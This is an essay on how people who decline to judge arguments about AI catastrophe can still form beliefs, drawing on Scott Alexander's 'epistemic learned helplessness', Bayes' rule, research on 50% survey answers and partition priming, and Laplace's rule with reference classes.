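# What People Believe About AI Catastrophe When They Decline to Judge the Arguments

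## What declining to assess an argument leaves undecided

Some AI researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a loss of human control that would be about as severe and just as permanent. The argument now reaches many laypeople, who lack the training to check its technical steps. In September, Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, told a general news audience that people inside the industry think AI could wipe out humanity within the decade. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) put the question to Sunday-morning television viewers. Suppose a retired schoolteacher sees reports like these and goes to a public lecture to hear the argument in full. She finds it convincing. On the way home she remembers a book about ancient astronauts that she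 found just as convincing in her twenties and believed for two years.

The case she heard goes roughly like this. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own. They will fail to work out how to give those systems goals compatible with human welfare. They will also make the systems highly competent, so the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals. AIs will then control the future and steer it against human interests. This version comes from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. The list gives counterarguments below it. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, explained the second step at a conference covered in NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026). He said developers train these systems on vast amounts of data instead of designing them part by part, so the developers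 may not understand what priorities the systems end up with. He put the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at roughly one in three, and said this number was an intuition from his research experience, not the result of a formal model.

Newcomers often react as the schoolteacher did. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, gave a 13-minute version of the case at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of audience polls taken at the start and end. Of the 89 people who answered both polls, 15 had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of those 15 gave a higher probability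 of catastrophe afterwards, and none gave a lower one. The group's confidence in its answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower probability afterwards and none gave a higher one.

These people chose to attend, and the speaker co-wrote the study, so the figures shouldn't be taken as representative of the general public. They are enough to show that a newcomer can easily find the case convincing. The study didn't test whether the same newcomers would have found a false case equally convincing.

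### Alexander's essay

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) turned the schoolteacher's second thought into a principle. The essay, which Alexander (2019) reposted with slight edits, starts from a friend's complaint that too few people have the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that anyone shown a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that doing so would be a terrible idea.

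His reason was his own history as a reader. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory who rearranged the chronology of the ancient world. The book seemed so obviously right that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. The ones he found seemed devastating. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted, and this went on for several more rounds. He got out by reading other cranks. Several were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis and also of a change in the Earth's orbit. Some of the arguments had to be false, yet all of them had convinced him, so he could not rely on feeling convinced to judge arguments about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years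 learning the field, so he decided to accept what the professors of archaeology think. If somebody brings him a good argument that they have the Early Bronze Age wrong, he will agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind.

A false argument can be supported by what seems like evidence people can see for themselves, as well as by rhetoric. In a later essay, *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander recalls that as a teenager he believed Graham Hancock's theory of a lost civilisation. He learned to scuba dive, went to a site where Hancock had reported underwater pyramids, and saw what looked like pyramids. He gave up the theory about five years later, after learning some history and enough geology to understand how natural processes can make rocks look artificial.

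Alexander recommends declining to assess some arguments, which means not letting an argument's apparent strength change one's belief because one does not trust one's ability to judge it. He trusts his own reason in most matters and declines to assess only notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks the average uneducated person should decline much more often, since any smooth talker could otherwise argue such a person into anything. He is also glad that some people never learn the habit. They are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, he writes, but only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

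People dispute whether AI catastrophe falls inside his exception. The schoolteacher knows little about the field, but the two sides disagree about whether its arguments are notoriously deceptive.

### Bayes' rule when every argument sounds good

Alexander adds, in parentheses, that ignoring the argument is the correct thing to do by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a degree of belief in the light of evidence. A degree of belief, or credence, is a probability from 0 to 100%. The credence that someone holds before taking a given argument or piece of evidence into account is their prior. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false:

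$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

Here $H$ is the claim and $E$ is the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the two gives the new odds.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a medical test as an example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4, a credence of 20%. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 3:4, a credence of about 43%.

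The same calculation applies to the lecture. The schoolteacher arrives with a credence of 20% in AI catastrophe, so her odds are again 1:4. The evidence is that she finds the lecture's case for catastrophe convincing. Suppose she would find such a case convincing 90% of the time if its conclusion were true. Remembering the ancient astronauts, she thinks she would also find it convincing 90% of the time if its conclusion were false. The ratio is 90/90, or 1, so her odds stay at 1:4 and her credence at 20%. A dull lecture that convinced her 10% of the time in either case would also give a ratio of 1, so the quality of the lecture makes no difference.

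The result depends on true and false cases convincing her at equal or nearly equal rates. If false cases convinced her only 75% of the time, the ratio would be 1.2 and her credence would rise to about 23%. Someone who thinks she is a poor judge of arguments, but slightly better than a coin flip, should therefore change her credence a little. To justify leaving it unchanged, she has to estimate her own reliability, and few people have any data on theirs.

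AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four casual polls of about 570 Americans in all. Each person gave a probability of extinction or disempowerment from very advanced AI, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave the probability again. One argument was a decoy. Its heading promised an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, though it ranked third from the bottom at raising their probabilities, so people did notice some difference. Presentation also mattered. In the first poll, which printed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their probability and 7 raised it. In the main poll, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. AI Impacts calls the exercise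 small and scrappy and did no careful error checking, and an irrelevant argument is not quite the same as a false one. Still, the poll gives the schoolteacher some reason to distrust the feeling of being convinced.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who commented under the 2013 post, replied that ignoring the argument is correct only under further assumptions about how a person's existing beliefs compare with the arguments on offer. Even if Alexander is entirely right, the schoolteacher who follows his rule multiplies her odds by 1, and the rule does not determine what those odds should have been. She follows it perfectly, but so do a neighbour who arrives at the lecture with a credence of 1% and leaves with 1%, and another who arrives and leaves with 50%.

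### Two fallbacks in one breath

A person who declines to assess an argument still needs something to supply either the number that gets multiplied by 1 or a course of action that doesn't require a number. Whatever supplies it is the person's fallback. Alexander mentions two fallbacks, one paragraph apart, and seems not to notice that there are two. He first accepts the ideas of people with professorships in archaeology, and then, in the remark about Bayes' rule, he sticks with his prior.

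In ancient history it hardly matters whether he means keeping his earlier beliefs or deferring to the professors, because what he believed before reading Velikovsky was presumably a schoolbook version of their view. His readers also treat the two as the same. *On Applied Epistemic Helplessness*, a Science 2.0 column, summarises the essay as showing that Bayesian logic favours sticking with mainstream experts and consensus. But the calculation above does not include expert opinion. The professors' agreement with a view is further evidence, with its own likelihood ratio, and anyone who accepts the view because they hold it is updating on that evidence. Doing so requires some reason to think that professors of this subject tend to be right, and finding that one cannot tell good arguments from bad does not provide it.

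On AI, keeping one's prior and accepting the researchers' answer can lead to very different credences. Before Soares spoke, the median answer of his Harvard audience was in the 40 to 60% band. Kestin and Soares compare this with a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher, answering a similar question, gave 5%. A listener with the typical starting view who decides that she cannot judge the lecture would stay at about 50% if she kept her prior and drop to 5% if she accepted the median researcher's answer. A listener who started at 0.1% would raise his credence fiftyfold by accepting it. The comparison is imperfect, because the Harvard question asked people to assume that AI companies would go on largely unimpeded and the survey of researchers did not. Researchers also disagree with one another, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) starts from a "massive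 divergence" among them. Still, no plausible correction would make the two fallbacks agree for everyone, because listeners start with different priors and the median researcher's answer is a single number.

Alexander had faced a milder version of this himself. In the 2013 text, he describes *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book attacking mainstream nutrition science, as terrifying. It made a strong case that the medical establishment can be very wrong, and he had no good standard for deciding whether to dismiss it as another Velikovsky or to stop trusting the establishment, and if the latter, how much of the establishment to reject. The 2019 version omits the passage. He also observes that ordinary people protect themselves by refusing any belief that sounds "weird", and that in some circles the belief that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. The belief a person falls back on therefore depends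 on what they and the people around them already believed.

### What declining is not

People who decline to assess the case for AI catastrophe often sound as if they had rejected it. But rejecting it would mean disbelieving it, and the glossary of an introductory philosophy textbook from Rebus Community defines disbelief as the belief that a claim is false. A schoolteacher who decides that she cannot judge a lecture on AI catastrophe has not thereby come to believe that its conclusion is false.

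She may have had the belief all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case, which requires no active reflection. For years she has assumed that her grandchildren will grow old. That belief is hard to reconcile with a catastrophe in the next decade, and declining to assess the lecture leaves it unchanged. To an onlooker she seems to have dismissed the argument, but she has only kept it from affecting what she already believes.

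Declining to assess the arguments is also different from suspending judgement. Someone who suspends judgement on AI catastrophe believes neither that it will happen nor that it will not. Philosophers mostly treat suspension as a position of its own. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, points out that it cannot be merely the absence of an attitude, since rocks also lack beliefs and are not agnostics. Friedman, in *Suspended Judgment*, describes the agnostic as neutral or undecided about which answer is true. Suspension is thus an attitude to the question of whether catastrophe will happen, while declining to assess is a policy about arguments. The schoolteacher can decline to assess the arguments and remain quite sure that there will be no catastrophe, and an expert who fully trusts her own judgement can weigh every argument, find them balanced and suspend judgement.

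Deferring means adopting someone else's answer because of who they are. Unlike declining, it can change a credence a lot, as it did for the listener who went from 50% to 5%. People often do both, as Alexander did with the archaeologists, and declining may well lead a person to look for someone to defer to. But a person can also decline without deferring to anyone.

The policy also applies to reassuring arguments. If an engineer explains to the schoolteacher why AI systems will stay under control, and she can judge that explanation no better than she could judge the lecture, she should ignore how convincing it sounds too. Someone who declines to assess frightening arguments but accepts reassuring ones will come to think catastrophe less likely, whatever the facts are.

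### What people believe and what they do

A person's credence does not determine how they live. Soares told an interviewer that he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity does not have a decade left, and Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* reports that he has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. A reader who commented on the 2013 essay wrote that his credence that we live in a computer simulation had gone from about 0 to about 60%, but that apart from debates his life was much the same. Alexander had never heard a coherent refutation of the simulation argument, but he had also never met anyone who fully accepted it and lived accordingly.

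Part of the difference is that some beliefs call for hardly any particular action. Beliefs about AI catastrophe do bear on choices, but how likely a catastrophe must be to justify a choice depends on the choice. The schoolteacher might think a 5% chance is plenty to justify writing to her representative about regulating AI, but nowhere near enough to justify spending her savings. She can also have only a vague estimate, or none, while her pension fund keeps investing for 2050. So a fallback may give her a belief, or only a course of action.

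Once she declines to assess the lecture, she has five fallbacks. She can keep the belief she held before it. She can assume that the coming decades will go much as past ones have. She can go by what most people seem to think. She can look up surveys of AI experts and adopt their typical answer. Or she can say "I don't know" and still make the decisions that an answer would have affected.

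## Keeping the belief one already had

The simplest course for the schoolteacher is to keep the credence she had before the lecture, if she had one. She had plans for her pension and hopes for her grandchildren, but she had never asked herself how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If a pollster had asked her before the lecture, she would probably have given a number anyway. Psychologists have studied where people get such numbers when they have little or no belief about the question.

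### Fifty as a way of having no idea

By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked people to estimate the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking. Surprisingly many respondents answered 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies to find out why. The extra 50s appeared when respondents had to supply a number themselves and vanished when they answered on a scale with explicit options. The researchers concluded that some people who write "50" are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty" and mean that they have no idea.

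Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 respondents to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and to say, for each number, whether it was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than people who gave other numbers to say that they did not know. Respondents with less education and weaker number skills gave 50% as their answer more often, and their greater tendency to say "don't know" partly explained this. The numbers that people called good estimates tracked facts that bear on survival (age, diseases and visits to specialists) more closely than the other numbers did.

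Those respondents were judging their own survival, which everyone knows something about. At least as many people are probably guessing when the question is about AI, though neither study tested that.

People who answer 50% because they don't know can distort a survey's average a good deal. Suppose 80 out of 100 people think the chance of AI catastrophe is 5%, and the other 20 have no idea and answer 50%. The average is 14%, although nobody thinks the chance is 14%. The median, the middle answer when all are put in order, is still 5%.

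For a single person the distortion is worse. If the schoolteacher wrote 50 at the door and now resolves to keep her prior, she must think a catastrophe is as likely as not. She can check whether she ever meant that. Suppose she would also have written 50 for an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, an asteroid and a runaway climate, each bad enough to end civilisation. If she took all five numbers literally, and the dangers were independent, she would have to believe that civilisation had a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of escaping them all, which she does not.

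Researchers can correct a set of answers for excess 50s after collecting them. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, developed two procedures that estimate how many people would have answered 50 on a printed numeric scale and then spread the excess over the other answers. They tested the procedures on their own earlier data and applied them to the judgements of specialists in groundwater pollution and its clean-up, so they did not think the problem was limited to laypeople. These procedures adjust the distribution of answers but can't show whether a particular person's 50 was a real estimate.

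The better remedy is to change how respondents enter their answers. In an online survey of a nationally representative Dutch sample, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, asked about events such as dying or catching flu. Some respondents typed a number, some marked a point on a line from 0 to 100%, and some used a line with a magnifier. Both lines produced fewer answers of 50% than typing did, especially among people with weak number skills, and fewer answers of 0% and 100%. So open questions seem to produce false certainty as well as false even odds. For an event that most people think unlikely, surplus 50s raise the average estimate and surplus zeros lower it.

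### Dividing the chances among whatever is on the list

People who don't know a probability sometimes answer 50%. They may also count the possibilities and give each an equal probability, which psychologists call an ignorance prior. If ten candidates enter a competition and you know nothing about any of them, your ignorance prior for each one winning is one in ten.

An even split across the possibilities depends on how those possibilities are divided up. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked about the same event in two wordings. Some people gave the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two outcomes, Sunday hotter or Sunday not hotter, and an equal split of 50%. Others gave the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes, one for each day, and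 an equal split of about 14%. Across three questions of this type, put to 94 people, 49% of those who read the longer-list wording answered with its equal split, against 19% of those who read the two-outcome wording.

To test whether the seven-day wording simply makes people give low numbers, Fox and Rottenstreich also asked for the chance that the warmest day would fall on a weekday. An equal split over seven days gives five sevenths, or 71%, while a two-way split gives 50%. This time, people who read the seven-day wording gave the higher answers.

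The 2003 samples were small. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five studies in a preregistered replication with 603 Americans. They asked every participant every question and varied only the wording. The table gives the median answers and, in brackets, the equal split that each wording suggests.

| What participants judged | Two-outcome wording | Longer-list wording |
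|---|---|---|
| Sunday will be the hottest day | 23.75% (50%) | 15% (14%) |
| Michigan will win a seven-team lacrosse title | 20% (50%) | 15% (14%) |
| IBM will gain most of 30 leading stocks | 10% (50%) | 5% (3%) |
| The warmest day will be a weekday | 60% (50%) | 71% (71%) |
| An applicant will get a job offer | 70% (50%) | 50% (10%) |

The job question is the closest to the schoolteacher's situation because participants had some relevant information. They knew that a company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, and they read part of a recommendation letter that described one applicant as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The wording still shifted the median by 20 points. So the list can affect a person's answer even when she knows something relevant.

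Even with the two-outcome wording, though, a third of participants put Sunday's chance within five percentage points of one in seven, which suggests that they counted the days. Every question in the set had obvious cases to count, whereas AI catastrophe has none. Respondents may therefore rely more on the wording when they judge AI catastrophe, but this replication did not test that directly.

Two results, one from the stock question and one from a bet, failed to replicate. On the stock question, Ding and Feldman found no reliable difference between the wordings, and 41% of each group answered within five points of 3%. In the bet, participants could take \$10 for certain or \$50 if IBM's shares rose by more than any other stock in the index. In 2003, 23% of participants chose the bet under the wording that suggested two outcomes, and 11% did under the other wording. In the replication the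 figures were 21% and 24%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Fox and Rottenstreich paid some participants according to their choice, while Ding and Feldman paid everyone a flat fee. Still, the bet was the only test of whether wording changes what people choose as well as what they say, and the larger replication found no evidence that it does.

Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, the recommendation that accepted the work after peer review, agrees but notes that the effects were mostly smaller than in 2003. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. These verdicts are closer than they look. Under the registered rule, support in three of the four studies would count as success and support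 in one or two as a mixed result. The rule did not cover a study in which only two of three questions showed the effect, which happened in the study with the Sunday and stock questions. Ding and Feldman decided afterwards to count that study as supported; otherwise, their rule would have given "mixed". This report needs only the modest reading that wording often moves stated probabilities, though by less than the early work suggested and not on every question.

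Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that a typical person starts from an equal split over the listed outcomes, adjusts toward what she actually believes, and stops too soon. Across five studies, they found that this bias toward an equal split shrinks as people know more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis, who elicit probabilities for a living, still show it.

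People may answer conditional questions, which are common in surveys about AI, in the same way. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav found that people asked for the probability of one event given another tend to divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, remove those the condition excludes, and report the share of the remaining cases in which the event occurs. Small changes in wording or grouping changed their answers.

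### The same belief on three lists

Suppose the scraps the schoolteacher has picked up about AI would, taken alone, put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. In odds that is 2:98. A pollster now shows her a list of outcomes. A simple way to model a person who starts from an equal split and adjusts halfway is to average the two sets of odds on a logarithmic scale with equal weight. This amounts to multiplying them and taking the square root:

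$$\text{reported odds} = \sqrt{\text{equal-split odds} \times \text{informed odds}}$$

If the list has two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the equal-split odds are 1:1. The square root of 2/98 is 1/7, and odds of 1:7 correspond to a probability of 12.5%. If the list has four outcomes and only one is catastrophe, the equal-split odds are 1:3 and the resulting probability is about 7.6%.

| Outcomes on the list | Equal split for catastrophe | Reported credence |
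|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% | 12.5% |
| Catastrophe; serious harm from which humanity recovers; mostly benefit; AI progress stalls | 25% | 7.6% |
| Extinction; permanent loss of control; neither | 67% | 16.8% |

The 2% is invented for illustration, and the equal weighting keeps the arithmetic easy. Someone who knew more would give the equal split less weight. If it had a quarter of the weight instead of half, the first two lists would yield 5.1% and 3.9%.

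In the third row, splitting the bad outcome in two raises the answer without adding any information. A pollster who lists several ways for AI to go wrong and then "none of these" will tend to get higher estimates of catastrophe than one who lists several ways for it to go right. A list can also lower the answer. A person whose informed credence was 60% would report about 55% on the two-item list and 41% on the four-item one. Short lists tend to raise the answers of people who start out thinking catastrophe unlikely.

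### What the surveys about AI collected

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has asked Americans in two surveys about the chance of human extinction from AI. In the first, respondents chose from a scale of verbal options, and an estimated 66% of US adults thought extinction "not at all likely". In a follow-up in June 2023, 2,407 respondents gave a percentage for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26% and the median 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and only 13% of the public would have answered exactly zero. Rethink Priorities weighted the results of both surveys to match the US population.

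If the two question formats had measured one settled belief, two thirds of the public would think extinction not at all likely while half put its chance at about 15% or more. At least 16% of the population would then have to be in both groups, describing a chance of about 15% or more as not at all likely. Perhaps a few people talk that way, but the more natural explanation is that many respondents had no number in mind until someone asked for one.

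The comparison is imperfect because Rethink Priorities does not state what period the earlier question, which produced the 66%, covered. A person can consistently think extinction very unlikely in the next few years and give it a 10% chance by the end of the century. The high average could come from people who had no idea and answered 50%, but it could also come from a minority who were sincerely alarmed. Rethink Priorities warned that the answers could be very sensitive to the wording and the response options, and that people who answer in percentages may not grasp what the percentages imply.

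In the same June survey, about 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" or less about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Worry about daily life is not worry about extinction, so this doesn't contradict the 15% answer. But it fits the idea that a person can write down 15% without having already believed that extinction was that likely.

In the AI Impacts polls, respondents' average answer before reading any argument was 24%, and the median was 11%. Some respondents typed their answer in a text box, some used a slider, and some pressed a button for a range. Those with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities. The pollsters suspect that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers look more acceptable. This is a guess from an informal poll, but it agrees with the research on answers of 50%, which also found that people are more willing to give small numbers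 when they can see them.

People who used the slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, after reading an argument, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice if you don't remember where it was. A respondent who had decided to ignore the argument could therefore have appeared to change their mind.

For someone who means to keep her prior, the belief she keeps may depend on how she was asked for it. If she had been given a verbal scale, she would most likely be keeping "not at all likely", whereas if she had been asked to write a number in a blank box, she would quite possibly be keeping 15%. By ordinary standards, the first answer dismisses the risk, while few people would board a plane that had a 15% chance of crashing.

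### Why an equal split is not neutral

A person who sees this might still say that she has to start somewhere, and that an equal split at least favours nothing. Her reasoning follows an old philosophical rule, the principle of indifference (also called the principle of insufficient reason), under which you give equal probabilities to outcomes when you have no reason to favour one over another.

The standard objection is that the rule gives contradictory answers, depending on how you divide the outcomes. Suppose the schoolteacher knows nothing, so she gives a 50% probability to a catastrophe by 2050 and, by the same rule, 50% to one by 2100. She must then give zero probability to a catastrophe between 2050 and 2100, which is a very strong opinion for someone who started with none.

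Making the list finer doesn't remove the difficulty, because some quantities have no natural units to count. In a textbook example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If you treat all possible lengths as equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a metre is one half. Those same cubes have volumes below an eighth of a cubic metre, so if you treat all possible volumes as equally likely, the chance is one eighth. If you know nothing else about the cubes, you have no reason to choose lengths over volumes, or volumes over lengths.

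Defenders of the principle reply that it was only ever meant for outcomes that one has grounds to regard as alike. That is a fair account of why it works for dice. The six faces have the same shape and size, and we know that the number of dots doesn't affect how a die tumbles, so the equal split rests on knowledge about dice. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" have no such symmetry, because one covers far more possible futures than the other. Ding and Feldman's participants seem to have sensed something like this, since many of them counted days even when the wording mentioned no count.

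Any probability that comes from counting a list of outcomes, such as 50% or 25%, depends on how a person or a pollster chose to describe the future. Someone who keeps one as her prior is relying on that choice, so being agnostic does not commit her to any of these figures.

### A belief older than the question

All of this applies less strongly to beliefs that people held before anyone asked. The schoolteacher's expectation that her grandchildren will grow old comes from experience rather than from counting outcomes. In her lifetime, most children she knew grew old, wars and epidemics ended, and several predicted disasters never happened. The belief responds to evidence, because she would have formed a different one in a country where most children died young. That gives her more reason to keep it than a number she made up on the spot.

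Some of the research on survey answers supports the distinction. In the 2012 study, the numbers that respondents stood behind tracked their age and illnesses better than the numbers they disowned, and Fox and Clemen found that the list of outcomes influences people less when they know the subject. She can also check roughly whether she had a credence before the question. If she did, she should get about the same answer from a blank box, a verbal scale and a list of outcomes, and the answer should fit with what she does. If she writes 50 in the box, ticks "not at all likely" on the scale and keeps paying into a pension she can't draw on for ten years, the expectation behind the pension is the best candidate for her belief, even though it has no number.

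This defence protects only beliefs that evidence shaped, and an old belief may not be one of them. Some philosophers, called epistemic conservatives, go further and hold that having a belief is already some reason to keep it. The schoolteacher's history is awkward for their view. She believed for two years that astronauts visited the ancient world, and she would have kept that belief if she had followed a policy of keeping the ones she had.

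It is also hard to say which earlier belief she should return to. Before the lecture she had seen the item on Sunday television, a few alarming headlines, and perhaps a column ridiculing the idea. These also contained arguments, or parts of arguments, and she could judge them no better than she could judge the lecture. They had already influenced the credence she brought to the lecture, so if she wants to discount every argument of this sort, she should return to the one she held before she had heard of the subject. Hardly anyone could reconstruct that. For most people it would be an unexamined expectation that life will continue, so returning to it favors dismissing the danger, whether or not the danger is real.

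An uneventful 1985 was about equally likely whether or not an AI catastrophe will happen in 2040, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change how likely she thinks that catastrophe is. Her experience does bear on the broader claim that predicted disasters mostly fail to happen and that the world usually absorbs new inventions. To apply that claim to her grandchildren's lives, she has to assume that the coming decades will resemble the ones she remembers.

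## Assuming that things will go on as they have

People call this assumption "normalcy", but the word covers three things. Some people infer from the record that AI probably won't destroy humanity, because earlier inventions did not. Others draw no inference but find it hard to take an unprecedented disaster seriously, which disaster researchers call normalcy bias. Still others follow a rule that whoever makes the unusual claim has to prove it. The economist Tyler Cowen comes close to this rule in the interview he introduces in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), where he argues that people who worry about AI need to make a more convincing case. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, called this sort of move "null hypothesis football", since the other side can just as easily assume danger until someone proves safety. People can use the rule to decide what to assume,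 but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so if the schoolteacher wants a probability, she has to infer it from the record.

### Counting past cases

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula for turning a record into a probability. If something has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, the chance that it will happen on the next trial is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

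The formula assumes that, before the counting starts, every possible underlying frequency is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. The imaginary trials dominate a short record but hardly matter in a long one, and they keep the formula from ever giving zero, even for something that has never happened.

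In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander supposes that there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture and that none of them killed humanity. Laplace's rule then gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the next invention. But if the next invention is a machine more capable than humans at everything, $s$ and $n$ are both zero, because nobody has ever built one, and the rule gives 1/2. That 50% comes entirely from the rule's two imaginary trials, so it is the same ignorance prior as before.

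Laplace knew that his rule was meant for someone who has only a count of past events to go on. He applied it to 5,000 years of recorded sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone considers similar enough to estimate a rate from. The table applies Laplace's rule to several classes that people might choose for AI. The hundred inventions and the dozen species are Alexander's round numbers, and the other counts are invented for illustration.

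| Reference class | Cases | Cases that ended in extinction | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions, counted finely | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Predictions that the world would end | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Major inventions since agriculture | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Inventions that changed nearly everything, such as fire and electricity | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| Machines more capable than humans | 0 | 0 | 50% |
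| More intelligent species succeeding less intelligent ones | 12 | 12 | 93% |

Every row uses the same arithmetic, so the differences come entirely from the choice of class. The three rows about inventions use the same history and differ only in how finely it is divided, which moves the answer from 0.01% to 8%.

Alexander offered the species row as a counter to the invention row. He wrote that each successor species, from *Australopithecus* to *Homo habilis* and so on, wiped out its predecessor. That is a doubtful reading of the fossils, because a species that gradually evolves into another has not been killed by it. But his point still stands. Members of the rationalist community around the website LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis", because each player answers the other's base rate with a new one, and nobody can win without an argument for preferring one class to another.

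Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, describes how the probability of a single event can change depending on how we classify it. He argues that versions of the problem arise for all the main accounts of probability, though many people had treated it as a problem only for those that define probability as frequency. More data doesn't remove the problem either. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce it for someone who makes many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case. AI catastrophe is an individual case, so this limit applies to it.

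To choose a reference class, the schoolteacher has to decide which features of AI matter. AI belongs with the steam engine if the important feature is that companies invent and sell it, but the steam engine is a poor guide if the important feature is that AI might pursue its own goals and be better than people at achieving them. The lecture was about this question, and she declined to judge it.

She might try to avoid choosing by splitting her confidence between two classes. If she is 90% sure that AI belongs with the hundred inventions and gives the remaining 10% to the class with no cases, her credence is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. To stay below 2%, she would have to be about 98% sure that AI is just another invention, which is a lot of certainty about a question she doesn't trust herself to judge. But the 50% still has no better basis than before. If she started the empty class at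 10% instead, her credence would be 1.9%.

Forecasters have run into the same trouble with a different question, which is when AI will match human abilities. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered applying Laplace's rule to the years in which researchers had tried and failed to build such a system. He found "severe problems" with the calculation and proposed a wider family of rules that includes Laplace's as a special case. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains, a forecaster who uses them has to specify the probability of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at one half. In the simplest version, if the first-trial probability is $f$, the probability after $n$ trials without the event is

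$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

With $f$ at one half and a hundred harmless inventions, this gives Laplace's 1%. With $f$ at one in a thousand, it gives 0.09%, so the inventions have barely changed the answer. Davidson chose his starting values using common sense and relevant reference classes, which is sensible but brings back the choice that the formula seemed to make unnecessary.

### What survivors can count

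Another weakness of the zeros in the table is that anyone alive to count past inventions will find that none of them killed everyone, however dangerous they were.

If a million civilizations each made a hundred inventions, and every invention had a 10% chance of wiping out its makers, about 27 civilizations would survive. Their historians would see a hundred inventions and no extinction, just as they would if inventions were harmless. Some philosophers think survival is evidence of safety, because it would be so unlikely if inventions were that dangerous. Others reply that the historians could not have found anything else, so the finding is not evidence either way.

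People can get around part of the problem by counting disasters that leave survivors. If inventions that kill everyone were common, inventions that kill a third of humanity would probably be fairly common too, and people would remember those. The Second World War, with all its new weapons, killed about 60 million people, fewer than 3% of those alive. So the record is some evidence, at least against dangers that also occur on smaller scales. It is weaker evidence against a danger that might have no smaller version, which is how some researchers see losing control of a very capable AI.

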